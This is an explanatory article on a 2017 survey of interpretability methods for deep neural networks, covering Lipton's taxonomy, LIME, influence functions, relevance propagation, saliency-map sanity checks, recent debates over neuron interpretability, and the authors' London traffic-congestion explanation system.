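# "Interpretability of deep learning models: a survey of results" (2017), co-authored by Alun Preece

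## What the survey is, who wrote it and why

*Interpretability of deep learning models* (2017), by Chakraborty, Tomsett and colleagues, is a six-page survey of methods for making deep neural networks understandable to people. Alun Preece, a professor of intelligent systems at Cardiff University, was one of the fifteen researchers who wrote it. It appeared at a workshop in San Francisco in August 2017, and the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published it in the conference proceedings with the subtitle "a survey of results". The researchers outlined several "dimensions" along which a model can be more or less interpretable, sorted earlier research by these dimensions and then looked for gaps in it. This account of the survey's content is based on its two published abstracts, its list of 49 references and other researchers' descriptions of it.

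Interpretability, in a loose sense, is how well a person can understand why a model gives the outputs it does. Researchers define it more precisely in different and sometimes incompatible ways, which is a major reason to write a survey.

### Deep neural networks as black boxes

A neural network is a program made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum, so its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer takes in the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer outputs scores for the possible labels. A network is "deep" when it has several layers between the first and last.

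A training procedure sets the network's weights automatically. It runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error in each output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the network classifies pictures it was not trained on.

Engineers call a system a black box when they know its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one to the other. A neural network is an unusual black box because its owner can read every weight. But there may be millions of weights, and a single one seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise as a reason, such as "the animal has pointed ears". Chakraborty and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people still mostly treated networks as devices that map an input to a classification, without explaining the steps between.

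### Why accuracy was not enough

"Interpretability of deep learning models: a survey of results" starts from the success of deep networks, which had come close to human accuracy at classifying images, text, speech and video. The obvious next step was to use them in medical diagnosis, planning and control, where someone has to decide whether to act on an output and so needs grounds for trusting it.

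The usual grounds for trusting a network are statistical. A network can attach a probability to its answer, and a tester can check whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. Chakraborty and colleagues accept such measures but say that trust also depends on how much a person can see of the network's workings. They therefore want a network to justify its answers in ways that people can understand and that give some insight into what happens inside it.

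Statistical tests can miss a serious flaw in a model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, retells a case from earlier medical research in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients had in fact died less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. Testing on further records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who could see how the model handled asthma would have had a reason to question it.

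Lipton also raises a difficulty for the survey's argument in the same paper. If trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and interpretability adds nothing. The case for interpretability then depends on conditions changing between testing and use, or on aims such as fairness that the accuracy score doesn't measure. Medical diagnosis and planning plausibly meet at least one of these conditions. However, the survey's abstract doesn't define "trust", so readers have to infer that it means more than confidence in a model's performance.

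### A paper from a defence research alliance

The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the survey. In September 2016 they had set up the Distributed Analytics and Information Science International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA) with an IBM-led consortium of universities and companies. Brady (2016) wrote in *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence* that the alliance would do research to help coalition forces from several countries share and analyse data and so form a common picture of a situation. The results of its basic research were to be public.

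The DAIS ITA alliance ran until 2021 and lists among its results techniques to help people quickly reach an "appropriate degree of trust" in AI systems when making high-stakes decisions. The trust has to be appropriate because an officer who trusts a bad output is no better off than one who ignores a good one. The survey came from the alliance's first year and seems to be groundwork for that aim, although its abstract doesn't mention soldiers or coalitions.

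The survey's setting was more plainly military. The workshop, the International Workshop on Distributed Analytics Infrastructure and Algorithms for Multi-Organization Federations, dealt with analytics shared between organisations. It was part of the third IEEE SmartWorld Congress, which, according to Unidata's *Call for Papers*, ran from 4 to 8 August 2017 under the theme "Smart Things Everywhere". In the IEEE's (2017) contents list, the survey starts on page 114 and the next paper on page 120. Nearby papers cover firewalls for coalitions and ways to make military coalitions' networks more agile. The same volume includes papers on smart homes, fall detectors and the tipping habits of taxi passengers, so a machine learning specialist was unlikely to come across the survey by browsing.

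The fifteen authors came from seven organisations. Supriyo Chakraborty, Richard Tomsett and Ramya Raghavendra worked for IBM, and Preece, Dan Harborne and Federico Cerutti for Cardiff University. Moustafa Alzantot and Mani Srivastava were at the University of California, Los Angeles, Simon Julier at University College London, Chris Willis at the defence company BAE Systems and Murat Sensoy at Özyeğin University in Turkey. Raghuveer Rao, Troy Kelley and Prudhvi Gurram were at the Army Research Laboratory, one of the two funders. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists the fifteenth author, Dave Braines, under both IBM and Cardiff.

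The alliance's page for the paper lists fourteen authors, leaving out Braines. All fifteen appear in the IEEE's contents list and in the computer science bibliography dblp, under *SmartWorld/SCALCOM/UIC/ATC/CBDCom/IOP/SCI 2017*, so fifteen is the right count for the published paper.

Long author lists were normal in this programme. DAIS ITA's *Forging Scientific Collaboration* counts 149 publications and other documents between September 2016 and January 2018, of which 132 had authors from more than one member organisation. Cardiff University's *Professor Alun Preece* lists him as the alliance's UK Academic Technical Area Lead from 2016 to 2021. The survey names fifteen authors, with Chakraborty first and Preece eighth. No public statement describes how they divided the work, so it would be a mistake to credit the survey's views to Preece alone.

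### Two abstracts, a month apart

The authors took the survey to two meetings and wrote a different abstract for each. The August abstract, written for the San Francisco workshop, accompanies the published paper. In September they brought a paper with the same title and a shorter abstract to the alliance's first Annual Fall Meeting.

Both have mostly the same content. In each, the authors state that interpretability consists of many dimensions, and promise to outline some of them, sort prior work by dimension and carry out a "gap analysis" of what remains to be done. They also distinguish two ways to interpret a network. One is in terms of its low-level parameters, as when a researcher finds that a certain unit becomes active for pictures of wheels. The other is in terms of input features, as when a doctor learns which part of a scan raised the score for a tumour.

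In August, Chakraborty and colleagues wrote that interpretability is "not a monolithic notion" because people differ in their level of understanding, which makes an interpretation partly subjective and implies a multitude of dimensions. In September, they still described many dimensions but no longer gave this reason. They also cut the sentence about statistical measures of uncertainty, so they no longer presented the need for visibility as a supplement to measures engineers already had.

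The August argument is more interesting than the September assertion, but it has a gap. If an engineer can follow a table of weights and a nurse cannot, interpretability depends on who is looking. But it could still be a single scale on which different people need different scores. To show that it has several dimensions, the argument also needs the premise that people want different things from an explanation, not just easier or harder versions of one thing. An engineer looking for a fault and a patient deciding on an operation probably want different things.

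Tomsett and four co-authors from the survey published definitions in 2018 that make interpretability depend on the person. They define an explanation as information that a system provides about the cause of an output, and an interpretation as the understanding that a person gains from it. Interpretability is the degree to which that person obtains and can use what the system makes available, so one can't say whether a network is interpretable without specifying to whom.

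### Lipton's taxonomy

The August phrase closely resembles one from a year earlier, when Lipton called interpretability "not a monolithic concept" in a paper for a workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. The survey draws on that paper's taxonomy. Lipton complained that researchers kept declaring their models interpretable without specifying what they meant. To address this, he separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what information it can give a person beyond its prediction.

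Transparency is understanding that comes from the model's own workings, and Lipton finds it at three levels.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation to the prediction. For example, anyone can work through a decision tree for loans in their head if it asks only whether the applicant has missed a payment and then whether income covers the instalments. Models of every kind quickly lose this property as they grow, and Lipton argues that a very deep tree or a linear formula with thousands of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree twenty questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, yet any single prediction takes only twenty answers, so a person might be able to follow each decision without grasping the whole tree.

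A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so one can read a weight as the strength of the link between an input and the outcome. Lipton warns against relying on such readings. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

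Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks, and wrote that their training procedures plainly worked but that researchers did not understand how.

Deep networks did badly on all of these levels in 2016. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, likewise concluded that full transparency is realistic only for small models such as shallow decision trees. Some researchers have since become more hopeful about understanding the parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons (units), even in models with trillions of parameters. If this holds, large networks are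 far more decomposable than Preece and his colleagues had reason to think when they wrote the survey, though still nowhere near simulatable. Understanding how all the parts work together is harder still. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at the AI company Anthropic, whose main goal had long been to fully understand networks' mechanisms, has turned towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

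Post-hoc explanation gives up the demand to follow the mechanism. Somebody takes a finished model, however opaque, and produces an account of its output after the fact. Lipton describes four common forms:

- Text. Researchers train a second model to put the first one's behaviour into words. In one project they trained it on explanations that human players had given of their own moves in a game, so its sentences could sound right without describing what the first model had done.
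- Visualisation. One can alter a picture step by step so as to make chosen units more active and then look at the result. With a network trained on many animal photographs, dog faces appeared all over the image.
- Local explanation. This covers one input at a time. A saliency map marks the pixels that counted most, typically by computing how much the score s would change with a small change in each pixel xᵢ, that is, the derivative ∂s/∂xᵢ. LIME, a method from 2016, instead fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that input.
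- Example. The system retrieves the training cases that the network represents most similarly, much as a doctor supports a treatment plan by citing earlier patients.

Explaining a model's decisions after the fact means that nobody has to accept a weaker model to get an explanation. Lipton remarks that humans are interpretable only in this way, since the process people use to decide may be quite different from the one they use to explain. But plausible explanations can be false. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" for decisions that were in fact based on race or gender, and a developer who tunes explanations until users are satisfied may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that mislead in the same way.

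Lipton adds that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is useful for organising the field but not absolute. Some post-hoc techniques try to establish what particular parameters do, which is an aim of transparency. Lipton also lists the saliency map as post-hoc, even though the derivative behind it is computed directly from the network's weights, whereas LIME needs only the model's outputs.

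## How the survey sorts methods, and how those methods have fared

### What is known of the scheme

The two abstracts contain few details about how the survey sorts methods, beyond the division between parameters and input features. Chakraborty and colleagues don't name the dimensions in either abstract or say which gaps they found in their analysis.

Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) report in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, a longer survey of the same field, that the 2017 paper takes its structure from Lipton's levels of interpretability. If so, its dimensions probably include simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

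This fits the abstracts' focus on parameters, since decomposability is about what a single weight or unit means. It fits less well with the August abstract's argument that interpretability has many dimensions because people differ. Lipton's levels separate the whole model, its parts and its training, so a scheme built on them would show what a method explains but not who could use the explanation.

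### What the authors gathered

The survey's 49 references give a better idea of what its authors had in mind. This report groups them by subject, but the grouping is not the survey's own.

Some of the references, including work led by Erhan, Zeiler, Yosinski and Nguyen, visualize what individual units respond to. Others, including Simonyan's gradient maps, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, attribute an output to parts of the input. Hendricks and colleagues trained a system to explain in a sentence why a photographed bird belongs to a certain species. Koh and Liang traced outputs to training examples.

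The survey also cites work that doesn't explain particular outputs. Some of it is theory, such as the "information bottleneck", the idea that a network's layers discard whatever in the input doesn't help predict the label. Some concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make the network get them wrong. A last group deals with the fairness and accountability of automated decisions.

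The list goes beyond the abstracts' division between parameters and input features. Pictures of units fall under parameters and attribution under input features, but Koh and Liang explain an output by pointing to a training example, which is neither.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. Suppose a classifier f gives a photograph x a score of 0.9 for "dog". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), makes many copies with random patches blanked out, and records f's score for each copy. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises

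L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

The first term measures how badly g fits f. It is the sum, over all altered copies z, of the squared difference between f(z) and g(z), weighted by πₓ(z), which is larger for copies closer to the original. The second term, Ω(g), measures how complex g is, for instance by counting the patches it uses.

Suppose blanking the dog's head lowers the score to 0.3, blanking the grass lowers it to 0.8, and blanking a ball changes nothing. The formula g = 0.2 + 0.6 × head + 0.1 × grass, where each patch counts as 1 if visible and 0 if blank, matches all these scores. If Ω allows only one patch, LIME keeps the head and drops the grass. The explanation is then easier to read but fits the scores slightly worse.

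LIME's user has to decide how simple the explanatory model g should be and how close an altered copy must be to the original to count. Different choices can produce different explanations of the same prediction. LIME also relies on the classifier's scores for photographs with parts blanked out, and such photographs may be unlike anything in the training data.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in simulations and with people, on tasks that included choosing between two models, deciding whether to trust a prediction and improving an untrustworthy classifier. These tasks address the survey's concern with trust more directly than a measure of fit would.

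### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a particular example had been missing from the training data. Retraining the network without each example in turn would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied this method from statistics to avoid retraining.

Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss, or error, over n examples. Now give example zᵢ a little extra weight ε in that average. The best parameters shift at the rate

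dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

Here ∇L(zᵢ, θ) is the gradient of the loss on that example, the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Where the loss is nearly flat, a small push moves the parameters a long way.

The last step is to work out what the shift does to the loss on the test input, by multiplying the shift by the gradient of that loss. With the sign reversed, this gives the example's influence score:

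∇L(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, explains that removing an example with a positive score should make the model less confident in its prediction. Removing one with a negative score should make the model more confident.

The estimate can be rough even for a model with one parameter. Suppose a model predicts a single number θ, with loss ½(z − θ)², from the training values 1, 2 and 6. The best θ is their mean, 3. For the value 6 the gradient is −3 and H is 1, so θ shifts at a rate of +3. Removing one of three examples corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1, to 2. The mean of 1 and 2 is actually 1.5. With thousands of examples the difference would be tiny in this model. Deep networks are harder to handle because their loss surfaces aren't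 simple bowls, and for a network with a million parameters H has a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. In the basic rule, a unit with relevance R gives its input xᵢ the share

Rᵢ = R × wᵢxᵢ / (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

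A linear unit with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1 has an output of 3 × 2 + (−1) × 1 = 5. If this is the score to be explained, the unit's relevance R is 5, and the inputs receive shares of 6 and −1, which add up to 5. The first share is positive because that input raised the output, and the second is negative because that input lowered it. If the next layer doubles the unit's output to 10, the unit receives a relevance of 10 and passes back 12 and −2.

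The derivatives of the original output are the weights, 3 and −1. They show how sensitive the output is to each input, whereas relevance also depends on how large the input was. One version of relevance propagation gives the same result as multiplying each input by its derivative, provided the network has no added constants and uses the ReLU function, which passes positive sums on and turns negative ones to zero.

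Constants make it harder to divide a unit's output among its inputs. If the unit added a constant of 4, its output would be 9, but its inputs would still contribute only 5, and the other 4 would come from the constant. Practitioners have several rules for handling this remainder, so they can produce different maps of the same output.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

A saliency map can mark the parts of a photograph that a person would expect and still reveal little about the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether a map reflects what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects it should change.

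In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces much the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map can't be explaining the link between images and labels.

Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did GradCAM, a method that uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, a filter that doesn't depend on the network or its training, produces very similar pictures.

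The result for input times gradient was less clear-cut. After the researchers had randomised many layers, the bird in a photograph was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance stayed similar. But once the top layers were random, the correlation between the original and new signed maps dropped almost to zero. The bird stayed visible largely because the method multiplies the gradient by the input. A black background pixel with the value 0 gets zero relevance whatever the weights are, so the shape of a white digit appears even in the map of a network that has learned nothing about digits. Input times gradient is a form of relevance propagation, so the warning applies to relevance propagation too.

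LIME has a similar weakness. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the first test on two image networks and finds that LIME's maps keep much of their structure under full randomisation, with a correlation of about 0.86 in the direction of local edges, though the ranking of pixels changes a lot. LIME cuts its patches from the image before it runs the network, so randomising the network doesn't change their outlines. Which patches LIME selects is therefore better evidence about the network than how neatly they follow the dog.

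Passing the tests doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map may change with the weights and still misrepresent them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation test only as a complementary check, noting that other researchers have found important shortcomings in the test's top-down form.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), Tomsett, Harborne, Preece and two more of the survey's authors asked whether one can measure the quality of a saliency map more directly. They examined two ways to score how well a map agrees with the way the network works. One removes pixels in the map's order of importance and averages the drop in the network's confidence. The other removes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's supposed importance with the resulting drop.

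They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until it classified 86% of the test images correctly, and scored maps from four saliency methods and an edge detector. They borrowed their checks from psychological testing, treating each photograph as a rater that ranks the methods. If the rankings agree no more than chance would produce, the best method on one photograph doesn't predict the best on another. They also checked whether the two scores were correlated and whether replacing removed pixels with the average colour or a random one made a difference.

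The metrics varied a lot between images, depended on implementation details and did not all measure the same thing. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that rankings of saliency methods based on them can be untrustworthy. The experiment used one network and one set of pictures, so it doesn't show that every such metric is useless. But if a doctor has two conflicting maps of the same scan, a method's good average score doesn't establish that its map of that scan is right.

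Later work has not solved the problem. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, judge that methods which explain an already trained model may not reflect its actual reasoning and often give fragile or misleading results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, cites evidence that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its explanation map, and that filling removed pixels with a fixed value can distort tests of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers report at least one randomisation test along with measures of faithfulness and stability. It also advises against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that barely responds to changes in the model's parameters.

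Saliency maps still have uses that don't require such claims. Fan and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow around them. If a map highlights the snow, an engineer can test the classifier on a bear without snow, so the map only has to suggest what to test.

### Reading individual neurons

Work on the parameter side ran into trouble because many units, or neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, in the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores a more or less arbitrary mixture of unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to re-express the first one's activity as a larger set of features,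 with few active at once.

The move from neurons to sparse autoencoders may not have been necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. They used neurons directly to trace which parts of a language model cause a given behaviour.

Cammarata, who had helped to establish the earlier view, went further in the October 2026 essay and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. In language models, Cammarata finds that neurons often develop new functions from existing ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it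 yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so the first and last functions would seem unrelated to someone who saw only those two.

Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The two figures come from different models and tools, and Cammarata says the newer figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

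Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons more strictly in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model made of many "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few process each token, or piece of text. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons at every step, the model's loss rose by just 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which is easier to rule out than text on a closely related subject.

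inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questioned how far the first result extends. The reply tested 23 open models and allowed each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues had used also looked less sparse once the count included an expert that is always on, which they had left untouched: it kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. So even if every neuron has a clear label, a person would have far too many to follow.

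This probably explains part of the disagreement between Cammarata and the critics, since researchers could label most neurons and still understand very little of what those neurons compute together. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch.

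In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a research programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fired for two unrelated inputs, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it added "John" to the output (the tool is called John the Ripper). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them represented something related to the fact.

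Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than a classifier trained for the job. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Neurons need no further training or labelled examples, so they could be worth using even where they don't quite match trained methods.

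Two large research teams had meanwhile become less committed to fully explaining how networks work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the similar change at Anthropic in 2026. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour, and the team needs to find out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved.

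One of the Anthropic team's tools for this, the "Jacobian lens", uses averaged derivatives to read out, in words, the concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that uses relevance propagation when computing those derivatives and discards groups of noisy ones. In their preliminary tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

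## Transparency and post-hoc explanation in the authors' own experiments

Within a year of the survey, several of its authors had built a system that offered both transparency and post-hoc explanations. They and their colleagues described the system and developed its underlying ideas in a series of papers that cite Lipton for the distinction between the two. These papers are evidence of how the authors understood the terms in 2018, not of what they wrote in the survey.

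### Two ways to detect a traffic jam

*Integrating Learning and Reasoning Services for Explainable Information Fusion* (Harborne, Willis and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses London's public traffic cameras to judge whether a road is congested. All four authors, including Preece, had worked on the survey. The system's two detectors are a neural network trained on labelled pictures and a "reasoner" that applies a rule its designers wrote.

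Twelve people labelled images from five locations over 24 hours as congested, uncongested, unknown or broken. This produced 4,117 labelled images, of which 3,967 were usable. The most common label was "congested" for 43% of them.

People disagreed about borderline pictures, so the researchers trained the network on degrees of congestion instead of a plain yes or no. If class i has vᵢ votes and u people chose "unknown", the picture belongs to that class to the degree

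pᵢ = (vᵢ + u + 1) / Σⱼ(vⱼ + u + 1)

For example, three votes for "congested", one for "uncongested" and one for "unknown" give 5 / (5 + 3) = 0.625. A single vote for "congested" gives only 2/3, so one person's opinion isn't treated as certain.

An existing image network turns each picture into a list of features, and a smaller network that the researchers trained turns those features into a congestion rating between 0 and 1. They report a precision of 0.98, so 98% of the pictures the network classified as congested were congested, and a recall of 0.96, so it found 96% of the congested pictures.

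These figures may be too favourable. The researchers set aside a tenth of the images for testing, which is about 397, or roughly 7,000 after cutting each image into overlapping crops and adding mirror images. But their results table covers 3,986 classifications, close to the size of the whole labelled set, so it may include training images. The images were also frames from short videos, so a random split can put nearly identical frames in both the training and test sets. The researchers give no accuracy figures for cameras outside the five locations.

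The reasoner works on video. One program picks out moving shapes, and an object detector checks every thirtieth frame to see which of them are cars. The reasoner then combines the cars' average speed across the screen, v, with the road's speed limit, s:

f = tanh(v × tanh(0.08 × s))

The function tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. If f is 0.4 or less, the reasoner reports congestion. The researchers chose the constants 0.08 and 0.4 after observing traffic at various locations.

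They tested the reasoner on 733 videos. It recognised 283 of the 334 congested ones and wrongly reported congestion in 91 of the other 399. Its precision was therefore 283 / (283 + 91) ≈ 0.76 and its recall 283 / 334 ≈ 0.85. The paper's text gives 0.79 and 0.87 but does not explain the difference. By either set of figures, the reasoner was clearly less accurate than the network.

### How the two detectors explain themselves

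The reasoner can show the speed limit, the traffic flow, the score it computed from them and the rule it applied. A person could apply that rule by hand, as Lipton's simulatability requires. However, the object detector that identifies the cars is a deep neural network, so the user can follow the rule but not why the detector classified a particular shape as a car.

The rule also doesn't match its description. According to the paper, the reasoner reports congestion when the ratio of car speed to speed limit is low, but the printed formula multiplies by a function of the limit instead of dividing by it. If v is 0.45, f is about 0.42 on a road with a limit of 30, which counts as flowing, and about 0.39 on a road with a limit of 20, which counts as congested. A true ratio would make the road with the higher limit look more congested. Either the formula is misprinted or the description is wrong.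 Readers can notice the problem because the rule is short enough to check, which is a point in favour of transparency.

The system can explain the network's ratings in three ways. The first is a saliency map from LIME, which shows evidence for congestion in red and evidence against it in green.

The system can also turn this map into a list of objects by blanking out everything except the regions that LIME marked as important and running the car detector on what is left. The list can be sent without the picture, which is useful if the picture is private or the connection is slow. A program can also check the list, so if the network classifies the picture as congested but the list is empty, the system can flag the picture for a person to review.

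Finally, the system can show similar training examples. For a picture rated 0.7, it displays one training picture rated near 0.6 and one rated near 0.8. Unlike the version Lipton describes, this one matches pictures only by their final rating, so they may have received similar ratings for unrelated reasons. The examples can show a user what a rating of 0.7 tends to look like, but they reveal little about why this picture received it.

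### Do the cars explain the rating?

To check the list of objects, Harborne and colleagues compared the network's congestion rating with the number of cars found in the salient regions. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.61. They concluded that the list appears to offer a useful explanation of the network's classification.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because congested roads have more cars on them. A network that recognised congestion from some other cue, such as the time of day, would tend to give higher ratings to pictures with many cars, so some correlation would be likely even if LIME had highlighted regions at random. A better test would compare the salient regions with random regions of the same size. The paper doesn't report such a comparison, or any test of whether the explanations help people.

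The network's rating had a correlation of 0.41 with the reasoner's, while the number of cars had a correlation of only 0.20 with the reasoner's rating. The lower figure makes some sense, since many cars can move freely and a few can be stuck. Harborne and colleagues use such disagreements to inform the user. The system could report that a road appears congested but that traffic seems to be flowing, which would alert the user to look more closely.

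### Where saliency maps belong

Lipton classifies saliency maps, including LIME's, as post-hoc explanations. Harborne and colleagues cite Lipton but put their LIME map under transparency, which they define as explanation generated from the signals that pass through the network. LIME uses only the network's outputs, not those signals.

Harborne and colleagues call the list of cars post-hoc but argue that it is still related to the network's decision process because it starts from a transparent explanation. If the LIME map only approximates the network from outside, that argument does not hold.

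In *Provisioning Robust and Interpretable AI/ML-based Service Bundles*, a later paper on the same traffic system, Preece, Harborne and colleagues return to Lipton's arrangement. They class all saliency maps as post-hoc, whether they come from LIME or from deep Taylor decomposition, a method closely related to relevance propagation. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett and colleagues also list LIME and relevance propagation together as explanation methods, and they equate "explanation" with Lipton's post-hoc explanation.

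In October 2018, Preece and colleagues distinguished transparency from post-hoc explanation differently in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*. They count a saliency map as "transparency-based" if it derives from the network's inner states, though they acknowledge that the visualisation itself is post-hoc. LIME doesn't qualify because it builds a local approximation of the model. They nevertheless use a LIME map from the traffic study as their example of a saliency map, and note in a footnote that it doesn't meet the definition.

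This is the most usable of the definitions, because one can check whether a method needs access to the network's internals or only to its outputs. But the paper doesn't apply it consistently, since it lists influence functions as post-hoc although they require access to the network's parameters.

An explanation that draws on a model's internals can still be inaccurate. Guided Backpropagation uses them, yet it failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. Preece and colleagues also warn that many attribution methods are unstable or unreliable. The term "transparency-based" therefore describes only where an explanation comes from, so its accuracy needs a separate test.

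The authors did not apply the definition consistently either. In the Cardiff University doctoral thesis *Human-Agent Knowledge Fusion*, Braines (2024) treats saliency maps, LIME and SHAP as post-hoc. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs according to their average contributions.

### What a request for transparency returns

The service-bundle paper shows why the classification matters in practice. It considers a military coalition whose members share sensors and software. A matching program selects a set of services, or "bundle", that can carry out a given task. Preece and colleagues extended an earlier version of this program so that users can also specify what kind of explanation the bundle must provide.

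Each service has a list of capabilities. The program looks for a bundle that covers the request without redundant services, then adds any services the bundle depends on. If a user asks for congestion detection with a list of salient objects, the program returns the neural network, LIME, the car detector and the service that compiles the list.

If the user asks for congestion detection with a "transparent explanation", the program returns only the reasoner and its car detector, because the paper classes only reasoning traces as transparent explanations and only the reasoner can provide them.

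Using the reasoner instead of the network could greatly reduce accuracy. If 430 of 1,000 scenes were congested, the reasoner would miss about 66 of them and raise about 130 false alarms, based on the error rates in the traffic study's tables. The network would miss about 17 and raise about 9. The comparison is rough because the network classified pictures and the reasoner classified videos, and the network's figures may be too favourable.

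Changing one line of the program would change its answer. If saliency maps counted as transparent, as in the traffic study, the program would also offer the network with LIME. Under the October 2018 definition, it would still reject LIME but would accept the network with a relevance propagation service. A user making the same request each time might not know that the result depended on how somebody had classified saliency maps.

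Users can also require a minimum accuracy, but with these services a request for both transparency and a precision of 0.9 would return nothing. A request for both transparency and robustness would also fail. For robustness, Preece and colleagues want at least two bundles that use different kinds of model, so that the strengths of one can compensate for the weaknesses of another, but the reasoner is the only detector with a transparent explanation. A user who asked only for diversity would get both detectors, including the reasoner and its trace.

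### Six roles

The authors' answer to the confusion over terms was to ask who needs the explanation. Besides defining interpretability relative to a person, Tomsett and colleagues describe six roles that people can have in relation to a system and suggest what each role requires. One of their examples is a system that helps a lender to decide on loan applications:

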